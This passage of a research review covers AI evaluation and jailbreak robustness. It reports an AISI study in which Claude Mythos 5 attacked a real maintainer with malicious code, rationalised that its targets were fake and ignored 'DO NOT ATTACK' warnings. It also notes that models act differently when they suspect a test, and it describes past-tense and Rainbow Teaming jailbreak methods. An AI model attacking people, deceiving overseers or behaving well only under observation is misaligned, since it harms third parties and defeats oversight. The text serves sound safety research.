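| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They also raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of their conduct rather than their skill) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training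 or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

These results also don't show that adversarial training taught the newer models to recognise tests, because AISI compared finished models without knowing in detail how Anthropic had trained them. More capable models may be better at noticing that a situation is artificial, whether or not they had adversarial training.

The models' written reasons for holding back are some evidence of why they did. The newer Claude models mostly wrote that the attack was out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its 0% looks less reassuring. But a model that suspects its conduct is being tested might also be more likely to write about scope and harm.

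Mythos 5's answers also differed from its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the original task in a simulator from the model's summary of its work, after adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. They suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, a developer who checked the training by asking questions would have overestimated how well it had worked.

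### What the tests can separate

Experiments that change only a model's belief about whether it is being tested can show that the belief affects its behaviour, but not how much of an improvement after training is due to that belief. To work that out, developers need to know how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they have little data on this if it suspects most tests.

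Claude Opus 5.5, for example, made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, its true rate in such scenarios is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. Suppose, for illustration, that it suspected a test in 80% of the runs. Only the other 60 runs would then show what it does when it suspects nothing, and its true rate in that situation could plausibly be as high as 5%.

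Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test is an unreliable measure of suspicion, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers included a test of alignment, but it had raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. The question may have prompted the idea, so the true figure could be anywhere in between. Unprompted mentions also don't rise with every new model. An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), found fewer of them in a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 than in the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5. More realistic test scenarios should reduce suspicion, but researchers can't use them to prove that none is left.

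Suspecting an alignment test is also different from believing that the environment is simulated, and the two can bias the results in opposite directions. A model may hold back if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, so the test underestimates how badly it would behave in real use. If it believes its targets are fake, the test may overestimate this, because the model may attack thinking that nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret.

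Such beliefs can also be wrong. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as a "persona" belonging to the exercise. When Järviniemi and colleagues later asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave many bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 12% of answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let it continue the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even when the model has written that nothing in it is real.

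## Can the examples be made more representative and more varied?

If all the attacks in training share a telltale feature, a model can learn to react to that feature. Developers can make this less likely by training on prompts closer to what people really write, or on prompts that differ more from each other. Researchers have tried both with language models, whose refusals can depend on small details of wording.

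### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) showed in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* how small those details can be. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, so that a request for instructions became a question about how people used to do the task. They tried 20 rewrites per request and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one of the answers harmful. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

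| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

R2D2's developers adversarially trained it against GCG, the gradient-guided text attack, but this did not protect it against requests reworded as ordinary questions about the past. An attacker has an advantage with twenty tries instead of one, but a single past-tense rewrite already worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o.

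GPT-4o resisted GCG much better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it was more vulnerable to the simpler past-tense attack. According to a second, stricter judge, GCG strings computed on another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, while putting requests in the past tense succeeded on 47% and 65% respectively.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or that models treat questions about the past as harmless history. They fixed the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests. When these refusals made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, none of the past-tense attacks on the other 50 requests worked. So the fine-tuning generalised easily to new topics, even though the model's earlier refusal training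 had not generalised to the past tense.

The fix also made the model refuse more harmless requests on similar topics, from 3% before fine-tuning to 22% afterwards. When refusals made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, the model refused only 6% of these harmless requests, but past-tense attacks still worked on 24% of the harmful ones.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have long been able to add past-tense requests to their training data, but only because somebody had thought of using the past tense.

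### Two gaps

Hu and colleagues use the past tense as an example of what goes wrong when the training prompts are a poor sample of natural language, which is a different problem from a weak search around each prompt. The min-max formula makes the distinction exact. Write ℓ for the worst-case loss around one prompt x, where y is the harmful answer that the attacker wants:

```
ℓ(x, y) = max over δ in S of  L(θ, x + δ, y)
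```

The trainer would like to lower the average of ℓ over everything that people might write. This average is the population robust risk. What the trainer can actually compute is the average over a finite training set, the empirical robust risk. Even that is too optimistic, because the attack used in training may not find the worst δ. The difference between the true risk and the one the trainer sees is therefore a sum of two gaps:

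```
population risk − risk found in training
    = (population risk − empirical risk)
    + (empirical risk − risk found in training)
```

A stronger attack narrows only the second gap. The past-tense failures fall in the first gap, as do the slightly grey digits that Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified.

It is hard to predict which changes in wording will matter. Hu and colleagues give translation into a rare language as a second example of the first gap, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion say refusals tend to carry over between languages but not between tenses.

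### Working backwards from the answer

Hu and colleagues developed Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) to narrow both gaps. DAT depends on a diffusion language model. A normal chatbot writes from left to right, so it predicts an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and can fill them in anywhere in the text, so when given an answer, it can fill in a prompt that might have led to it.

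DAT has five steps:

1. Take a harmful request from a standard collection, together with an answer that complies with it.
2. Keep the answer fixed and have the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts that could have come before it.
3. Try each prompt on the model to be trained, have a judge score the replies, and keep the 16 prompts that work best.
4. Alter the embeddings of each remaining prompt, step by step, to make the harmful answer more likely.
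5. Train the model to refuse these altered prompts, while keeping its replies to ordinary conversations close to what they were before.

Steps 2 and 3 address the first gap, and steps 4 and 5 address the second. Steps 4 and 5 are slightly modified from Xhonneux and colleagues' method of training on altered embeddings. The main experiments used 1,600 generated prompts.

Starting from harmful answers saves effort. Most real prompts would never lead to a harmful answer, so a random sample of them would contain few useful examples. This approach is also the natural one if the model must never give certain answers, whatever the prompt.

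### The bound and its assumption

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts is nearly as good as training on real ones if the generator is accurate enough. They measure accuracy by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common. Suppose that, averaged over harmful answers, the distance between the real prompts and the generated ones is at most ε, and that the loss ℓ always lies between −M and M. Then

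```
| population risk − risk on generated prompts |  ≤  2Mε
```

To prove this, let t be the distance between the two distributions of prompts for one harmful answer. Moving a share t of the probability turns one distribution into the other. At worst, all of that share moves from prompts with loss −M to prompts with loss M, which changes the average loss by 2M · t. The average of t over the harmful answers is at most ε, so the overall average loss changes by at most 2M · ε.

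Suppose a tenth of the real prompts for each harmful answer are in the past tense and the generator never writes in the past tense. Then ε is at least 0.1, and the bound allows the true risk to be 0.2M higher than the risk on the generated prompts. Any two averages of a quantity between −M and M differ by at most 2M, so the bound is informative only if ε is well below 1.

Nobody has measured ε, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since that would require knowing the true distribution of prompts. The bound also describes a somewhat different procedure from the one in the experiments. It assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of what the generator writes, whereas step 3 keeps the most effective 16 in 1,000. It also assumes that the harmful answers come from their natural distribution, but in the experiments they came from a fixed collection. Finally, the bound is on an average, so it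 barely constrains rare failures. A phrasing that makes up one prompt in a million hardly affects either side of the inequality, even if the model fails on it every time.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

Hu and colleagues tested DAT on 100 harmful behaviours from a different collection, using five attacks. GCG and PAIR both search for a prompt that works, and PAIR does so by having another language model rewrite the request. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of the request with scrambled words and odd capitals. The direct attack asks the original question 1,000 times. Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model, as DAT does in training.

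The table shows the share of behaviours that each attack broke and the share that at least one attack broke. The last column shows the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, from a test called XSTest, that the model answered.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
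| Altered embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Latent adversarial training alters the network's internal activations, and MixAT combines text attacks with altered embeddings. At least one attack worked on 36% of behaviours after DAT, compared with 77% to 94% after the four other methods. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the figure was 18% after DAT, compared with 75% and 93% after the two other methods tested.

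The rows for altered embeddings and for generated prompts alone are good evidence that the two gaps are real. Training on altered embeddings stopped Best-of-N completely but hardly affected inpainting. Training on unaltered generated prompts did the reverse. DAT combines the two and was the only method that did fairly well against every attack.

However, nearly all of DAT's advantage comes from the inpainting attack, where the test prompts come from the same kind of generator as the training prompts. On Llama-3-8B, the other four attacks together broke 8% to 18% of behaviours after DAT and 4% to 10% after MixAT, depending on how much the attacks overlapped. So without inpainting, DAT would look no better than MixAT on this model and might look worse. For Qwen2.5-14B, the ranges are 5% to 8% for DAT and 5% to 7% for MixAT.

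The result still has some value. The test behaviours differed from the training behaviours, and the generator's prompts worked on other models more often than those from GCG or Best-of-N, so they seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share. But defences often do well against the kind of attack they trained on, as this one did. Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated prompts, the two failures that motivated their method. The five general-purpose attacks also don't show what an attacker who adapts to the defence could do.

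DAT also made the model less willing to answer harmless requests. It answered 66% of those in XSTest before DAT and 46% after. The other methods caused a similar drop, except for Circuit Breakers, whose training had included XSTest. Developers can make DAT more lenient, and at every level of willingness that Hu and colleagues tried, it resisted inpainting better than the other methods. But when they tuned it to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was only about as robust as the earlier methods were at their stricter settings.

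### More prompts or better prompts

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the number of generated prompts per behaviour. With one prompt, inpainting broke 54% of behaviours, and with 16 it broke 22%. The main table gives 32% for what should be the same set-up. The models in this experiment answered only about 40% of the harmless requests, so they may have refused more requests of every kind.

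The paper presents the improvement as evidence for its theorem, but the theorem concerns the generator's accuracy, and writing more prompts with the same generator doesn't make it more accurate. More prompts do better represent what the generator can produce, which is useful if attackers use similar prompts.

They also compared the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour with the 16 least effective. Training on the most effective, which made the harmful answer likely, left the model robust on 78% of behaviours. Training on the least effective left it robust on 39%, less than the 46% it reached with a single effective prompt. Hu and colleagues conclude that the training prompts must come from the part of natural language that tends to produce harmful answers. But they selected prompts by how well they worked on the model, not by how natural they were. The result could equally mean that a model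 learns little from attacks that fail, which is why adversarial training looks for attacks that succeed.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

A generator that imitates natural language produces varied examples by default, but rewarding an attacker for success tends to make its attacks less varied. Perez and colleagues' attacker, for example, kept generating questions for chatbots about being invisible.

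In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured this loss of variety during adversarial training. An attacking model and a defending model trained against each other for 12 rounds, and the attacker was rewarded only for success. Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours, converted them to embeddings, and measured the average distance between attacks on the same behaviour. In three separate runs, this distance fell to 61–63% of its value before training. Meanwhile, the share of behaviours on which the first attack broke the original defender rose from 0–4% to 58–85%.

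The type of attack also changed. Before training, none of the 20 successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical case. Over the last three updates, 63% of successful attacks across the three runs did, though in one run only 38% did. In the other two runs, most of the successful attacks that the defender could learn from late in training were variations of one idea.

Tava decided to stop training after seeing the distance fall, which may exaggerate the effect. The attacks also got longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length gave 68% to 72% instead, still a clear loss. No run kept the defender fixed, so the experiment can't show whether changes in the defender contributed to the narrowing.

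### Searches that reward variety

A search can require variety. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from evolutionary computing that keeps an archive of the best solution of each kind. Its archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning or self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

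The search repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random, and pick a different cell to aim for, preferably one whose current prompt is weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell, first changing the risk category and then the style.
3. Throw the new prompt away if its wording is too close to the old one.
4. Give it to the target model, and have a judge compare the reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell.
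5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more unsafe reply.

A trick that works in one cell can spread to others. Searches that wrote new prompts from scratch, or only improved prompts within their own cells, did worse. After 2,000 repetitions, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked on Llama-2-chat-7B, and 98% on two less carefully trained models.

The third step is needed to keep the prompts varied. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike because the search reused the same effective prompt in many cells. Every cell was full, so counting filled cells would not have revealed this repetition.

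Samvelyan and colleagues then built 15 archives against Llama-2-chat-7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three. The attack success rate on those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. PAIR's success rate on a separate set of harmful behaviours fell from 14% to zero. The model did about as well as before on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

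But when Samvelyan and colleagues ran the whole search again on the trained model, 39% of the prompts in the resulting archive worked. The test archives had come from the same search against the same untrained model, so they mostly showed that the model had learned to handle what that search had found before. The new search looked for prompts that still worked after training. 39% is still much lower than 92%, and they expect further rounds to reduce it.

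*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method by training several attacking models, each responsible for some of the styles. The program picks a risk category and a style, and the attacker earns a high reward only if the attack works and two judging models recognise both the category and the style. The grid has 14 categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. Compared with earlier ways of training attackers, the method raised the share of cells filled by 27.6% and the archive's total harmfulness score by 26.0%.

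### Whether variety helps the defender

The evidence is mixed on whether more varied attacks make better training data. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, looked for variety in the answers instead of the prompts. Sampling many answers to one request can turn up a rare harmful one, as Angell and colleagues found, but most of the samples are near-identical refusals. The method of Hajra and colleagues starts many answers, drops those that resemble each other or look unpromising, and continues the rest. It found about as many failures as plain repeated sampling while using 8% to 29% of the computation.

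The harmful answers then served as training examples of what not to say. After training on these more varied failures, attacks succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% when the examples came from plain sampling and 41% when they came from an older method of producing varied text.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) found no such benefit. A process reward model scores each step of another model's reasoning. The attacks replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and added text to raise the overall score. The added text was usually confident-sounding steps presented as checks of the result. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five edit sizes.

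Before training, the attacks fooled the model on 8 of 54 test problems. Training on attacks from the archive reduced this to between 2 and 4. Training on random attacks, on every kind of attack in the grid, or on only the strongest attacks reduced it to 2. Shihab and Afrin conclude that the adversarial training, not the archive's variety, caused the improvement. However, all 20 attacks the search found for training were of the same kind, the added checking steps, so the archive had hardly any variety. An archive can contain different kinds of failure only if the model has them and the search can find them.

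### Variety along chosen lines

Searches like Rainbow Teaming spread their attacks over categories that someone chose beforehand, and Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this about Rainbow Teaming. If the categories don't distinguish tense, the search could fill every one with prompts in the present tense, and a model trained on them might still fail when a request is in the past tense.

The grids come close to including the past tense. One of Wang and colleagues' styles is the historical scenario, and the example they give their judging models is a question about how someone made a poison a year earlier. But they define the style as using history to justify or normalise bad behaviour, which a plain past-tense question doesn't do. A search could therefore fill these cells with stories about ancient wars without trying a simple change of tense.

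Each added dimension multiplies the number of cells, so the number of repetitions needed grows quickly. Rainbow Teaming used 2,000 repetitions for 100 cells, or 20 per cell. Adding three tenses and 20 languages would produce 6,000 cells, which would need 120,000 repetitions at the same rate. The grid would still leave out all the other differences in how people write.

Large grids also tend to stay partly empty. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a search over six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six lengths. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells and stopped making progress after about 20 of its 30 generations. An empty cell may mean that the search was too weak or that the combination makes no sense.

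Coverage figures are hard to compare because researchers count different things. In *Manifold of Failure* (2026), coverage is the share of grid cells that the search visited, whether or not it found a failure there. The search covered 72% of the grid for GPT-5-Mini, which never gave a seriously harmful answer, and 63% for Llama-3-8B, which gave them almost everywhere the search went. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a threat category as covered once a single prompt in it works. It reports full coverage of six categories, based on 47 failures.

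Researchers often measure variety by the distance between embeddings, which avoids some of these problems because it needs no categories. But this measure also depends on a choice, because embedding models differ in which texts they place close together. In two of Tava's runs, the distance between attacks ended at 64% and 62% of its starting level. By then, 79% of the successful attacks in one run used fiction or hypothetical cases. In the other run only 32% did, and three other strategies accounted for 30%, 19% and 17%. The two attackers were about equally varied by distance, but a developer would learn much more from the second.

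Different measures of diversity can even reverse a ranking. Samvelyan and colleagues found that their Rainbow Teaming prompts were more varied in wording than PAIR's. *OpenRT* (2026), which compares many attacks using its own measure, gives PAIR one of the highest diversity scores, 0.787, and Rainbow Teaming a score below 0.001. It found that Rainbow Teaming wrote virtually identical prompts for different requests. The two comparisons may have used different versions of the attacks, but a developer who had read only one of them would think the question more settled than it is.

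Using the same list of techniques to write the attacks and to score their variety also risks circularity. *AutoPI* (2026), on prompt injection, takes two precautions against this. A separate program labels the successful attacks by what they contain instead of what the attacker intended, and a second measure of variety does not use the list.

A list of goals has the advantage that people can inspect and add to it. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that an attacker trained against a general safety classifier may learn to provoke only swearing, even if the classifier can recognise many other problems. They gave their attacker a written description of each goal and trained it on some of the goals. It also got better at achieving goals it had not been trained on. A developer can therefore aim such an attacker at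 a new kind of failure without retraining it, but still has to think of the failure and describe it.

### What a coverage figure can promise

Shihab and Afrin prove that even high coverage of the cells within the chosen categories puts no limit on how severe the worst remaining failure can be, because the worst failure may be in a cell that the search missed. They tested this on an artificial grid of 576 cells where they knew the severity of each cell's failure. After they repaired the 96% of cells that the search had covered, the worst remaining failure was still 62% as severe as the worst one at the start.

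Coverage limits how many cells can still contain serious failures. If a developer has repaired 96% of the cells and can prove that the repairs worked, at most 4% still do. The share of users affected could be larger, because one unrepaired cell may contain most of what people ask.

To limit the worst case, a developer also needs to know how far any possible attack can be from the nearest one tested. Let r be the largest such distance, and let K be the most that severity can change per unit of distance. If no tested attack has a severity above s after the repair, then

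```
worst remaining severity  ≤  s + K · r
```

Shihab and Afrin put rough values from their reward model into this formula. With 5 to 20 of the 25 cells checked, the limit stayed at 0.48, above the 0.294 severity of the worst failure they had found before any repair. It fell to 0.02 only when they assumed all 25 cells had been checked. Even then, the formula treated all attacks in a cell as the same, although two texts in one cell can differ greatly.

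For ordinary language, a useful limit would require a measure of distance under which similar prompts always get similarly safe answers. Rewording a request as a question about the past changes it very little by most standards, yet doing so raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 57%.

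## Can every unsafe region be listed, and at what cost?

A grid of attack styles contains only the styles that somebody put in it. For a controller with a few numerical inputs, a program can search the whole input space and list every unsafe region. Researchers call this enumeration. Its computing time grows very quickly with the number of inputs and the size of the controller's network.

### Deciding, measuring and listing

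A developer can use a verifier to check whether any counterexample exists, measure how much of the input space the counterexamples fill, or find exactly where they are. For the toy network with two inputs, counterexamples exist and fill the triangle in the top right corner of the square, which is 0.5% of the input space.

For ReLU networks, even the yes-or-no question of whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, which in this case means running the network on a proposed counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the question stays hard for networks with a single layer, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026)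 shows that making a deep network narrow doesn't by itself make the question easier.

Measuring the volume of the unsafe regions is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Marzari and colleagues proved this by building networks from logic puzzles so that each solution to a puzzle corresponds to exactly one counterexample. They treat the input space as a very fine grid, so measuring a volume becomes counting points. Listing the unsafe regions is at least as hard, since anyone with a complete list of non-overlapping boxes can add up their volumes.

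These results are about exact answers in the worst case. Random samples often make it easy to estimate the volume roughly, but that estimate doesn't show where the failures are.

### Splitting the input space into boxes

The tool ProVe, which found the violations in the grid agents that never collided in testing, combines two ideas. One is interval propagation, which takes a box of inputs and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each neuron could have. If the highest possible output is acceptable, every input in the box is safe.

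For the toy network, this takes one addition. The output rises with both inputs, so it is highest at the box's upper corner. If the two inputs there add up to at most 1.9, the box is safe. If they add up to more than 1.9 at the lower corner, the whole box is unsafe. Otherwise the box is undecided, and the program splits it and tests the parts.

The full square is undecided because the coordinates of its upper corner add up to 2 and those of its lower corner add up to 0. When it is cut into quarters, three of them have upper corners whose coordinates add up to 1 or 1.5, so they are safe, and only the top right quarter is undecided. Quartering that one leaves a single undecided box with sides of 0.25, and a third round leaves one with sides of 0.125. After three rounds, 63/64 of the square is proved safe, and every counterexample must be in the remaining box.

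The next rounds leave some boxes undecided because the triangle has a slanted side that no set of boxes can match exactly. After five rounds, three small boxes are unsafe throughout and seven are undecided, which puts the violation rate between 0.29% and 0.98%. After ten rounds it is between 0.49% and 0.51%, with 205 boxes undecided. Each round roughly doubles the number of undecided boxes and halves their total area. The splitting would never end, so ProVe stops when the boxes reach a chosen minimum size. Its proofs of safety are certain, but some of what it can't prove safe at that size may be safe too.

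In larger networks, interval propagation also overestimates the range of outputs. Suppose two neurons both compute x1 and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always zero, but interval propagation treats the neurons as independent and puts the output anywhere between −1 and 1. Halving the box halves this error, so splitting helps here too, but the overestimates mean that a real network needs many more splits than the toy network.

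### More inputs, more boxes

Halving every side of a box produces 4 smaller boxes when there are two inputs and 1,024 when there are ten. The table compares the two-input toy network with the ten-input version from earlier, which fails only when the amounts by which its inputs fall short of 1 add up to less than 0.1.

| Round | Side of each new box | Undecided boxes, 2 inputs | Undecided boxes, 10 inputs |
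|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 7 | 286 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 13 | 8,008 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 25 | 646,580 |

With ten inputs, the program finds its first completely unsafe boxes in round seven, after testing about 8 million boxes in that round. It finds 66, which together make up only 0.2% of the unsafe region. Splitting still does far better here than random sampling. By round three, the program has confined every possible failure to one small corner.

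The running time depends on the shape of the unsafe region as well as the number of inputs. If a network failed whenever x1 was above 0.995, the program would need to split only x1, however many other inputs there were. But unsafe regions are not always this simple. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that brute-force enumeration is essentially optimal in how its running time grows with the number of inputs.

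Marzari and colleagues measured how long exact counting takes. Their program uses a verifier to check whether each box contains a counterexample and whether it contains a safe input. If it contains both, the program splits the box. For small networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the count took between three and four hours. With five or ten inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

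### Measuring without listing

A faster method, CountingProVe, cuts the space in two, keeps one part at random, and repeats this until it can count the counterexamples in the remaining part exactly. After s cuts, each counterexample has a 1/2^s probability of being in that part. Multiplying the count by 2^s therefore gives the right total on average, even if the cuts divide the counterexamples unevenly.

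One such estimate could be far too high, so the program divides it by a safety factor 2^β. The result is now 2^β times too low on average. A quantity that is never negative exceeds 2^β times its own average with a probability of at most 1/2^β, so this is also the most often that a single run can overestimate the true number. The program makes t independent runs and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if every run was:

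```
chance that the lower bound is wrong  ≤  2^(−β·t)
```

With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^−7, or 0.8%. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

For a two-input network with a true violation rate of 20.8%, CountingProVe took 42 minutes and put the rate between 19.7% and 22.6%. After four hours, it put the rate between 2.35% and 5.22% for one network in ACAS Xu, a standard set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. An ordinary verifier would have returned a single counterexample, without showing the developer whether violations were rare or common.

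*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method works poorly when failures are rare, with a violation rate below about 1%, and uses ProVe or another exact verifier in those cases. The range also doesn't show where the failures are.

### Listing the linear pieces

Another exact method divides the input space into pieces according to which of the network's ReLUs are on. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Within each piece, the whole network is a linear function, so a few linear inequalities describe all the counterexamples there.

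The toy network has one ReLU, so it has two pieces. When the ReLU is off, the output is zero and there are no counterexamples. When it is on, the output is x1 + x2 − 1.9, and the counterexamples are the points of the square where this is positive. This gives the exact triangle without splitting boxes or leaving any undecided. The ten-input version also has just two pieces. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, because N of them can be on or off in up to 2^N combinations.

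*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) applies this method to networks used to advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLUs, which allows about 10^81 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, though most of them never occur.

Teuber and colleagues started from a mathematical description of safe manoeuvres. Earlier researchers had proved, in a logic designed for physical systems, that aircraft keeping to these manoeuvres never collide. The team therefore only had to check that each piece of advice was one of these manoeuvres, and the earlier proof then ruled out collisions in flights of any length. The description contains curved boundaries, which ordinary verifiers can't handle, so the team used straight approximations and then tested every apparent counterexample against the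 exact boundaries.

For encounters with an aircraft in level flight, the program checked eight cases that differed in the previous advice. Two were safe, and proving this took about 20 minutes per case. The other six were unsafe, and listing all the counterexamples took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per case. In one case, the program found the first counterexample after about two minutes and needed more than five hours to find the rest.

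Each list contains between 5,259 and 49,428 pieces. Many neighbouring pieces may join into one unsafe region, so there may be fewer separate regions than pieces. In one failure, the network gave the pilot advice to climb and then reversed it, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

A proof of this kind is conclusive only for the cases it covers. The team left out the network's "clear of conflict" advice. They also found counterexamples for climbing or descending aircraft, even in the two cases that had been safe for level flight.

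### A fence around the failures

A developer who can't list the unsafe regions exactly may still be able to enclose them in a larger set. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) compute a set that is certain to contain every input leading to a given kind of output. They choose a direction in the input space, prove how far the unsafe inputs can extend in that direction, and exclude everything beyond. They repeat this in other directions to bound the set on all sides.

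This guarantee is a proof, so it has no confidence level. If the fence encloses nothing, the network is safe. Otherwise, the proof doesn't show how much of the enclosed region is unsafe, if any.

How closely the fence fits depends heavily on the directions of its sides. In the toy network, if every side is parallel to the axes, the best fence is a square with sides of 0.1, which has twice the area of the unsafe triangle. With ten inputs, the best such fence has 3.6 million times the volume of the unsafe region. One slanted cut would make the fence exact in both cases, but the developer has to know which slant to use. Kotha and colleagues say that their method works best with boxes when there are many inputs and would struggle with more complicated shapes.

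For a controller with two inputs, one method drew a boundary around the states from which the controller would hit an obstacle ten steps later. The boundary enclosed 1.46 times the true area, compared with about 4,000 times for an earlier method. A single boundary also encloses any safe states between two separate unsafe regions. In another example with two inputs, a single boundary enclosed 4.39 times the true area. Dividing the space into four parts and drawing a boundary in each reduced this to 1.14 times.

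### Lists with a confidence level

Faster methods replace some of the proof with sampling. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe, which splits the input space as ProVe does but tests each box with 3,500 random inputs. It lists the box as safe if all of these inputs are safe, lists it as unsafe if all are unsafe, and otherwise splits it.

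ε-ProVe is much faster than exact counting. On one of the two-input networks that had taken hours to count exactly, it took 0.4 seconds to list 78.5% of the space as safe, when the true figure was 79.1%. On one of the ACAS Xu networks, it took 27 seconds to list 97.5% as safe, when the true figure, estimated from a million random samples, was 99.25%. A developer who treated everything outside that list as unsafe would avoid 2.5% of the space, though only about 0.75% is unsafe.

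The method has two guarantees, which together hold with 99.9% confidence. One is that at most 0.5% of each box listed as safe is unsafe. This applies the rule of three to every box and has the same weakness. In the toy network with three inputs, the unsafe corner fills 0.017% of the cube. 3,500 random inputs would all miss it more than half the time, and ε-ProVe would then list the whole cube as safe at the first step. With five network inputs, this would happen almost every time. The guarantee would still hold, because the corner is much less than 0.5% of the cube.

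The other guarantee is about coverage. It applies if the safe part of the space can be cut exactly into boxes whose sides are at least k times as long as those of the smallest box the method considers. With d inputs, the list then covers at least this share of the safe part:

```
((k − 2) / k)^d
```

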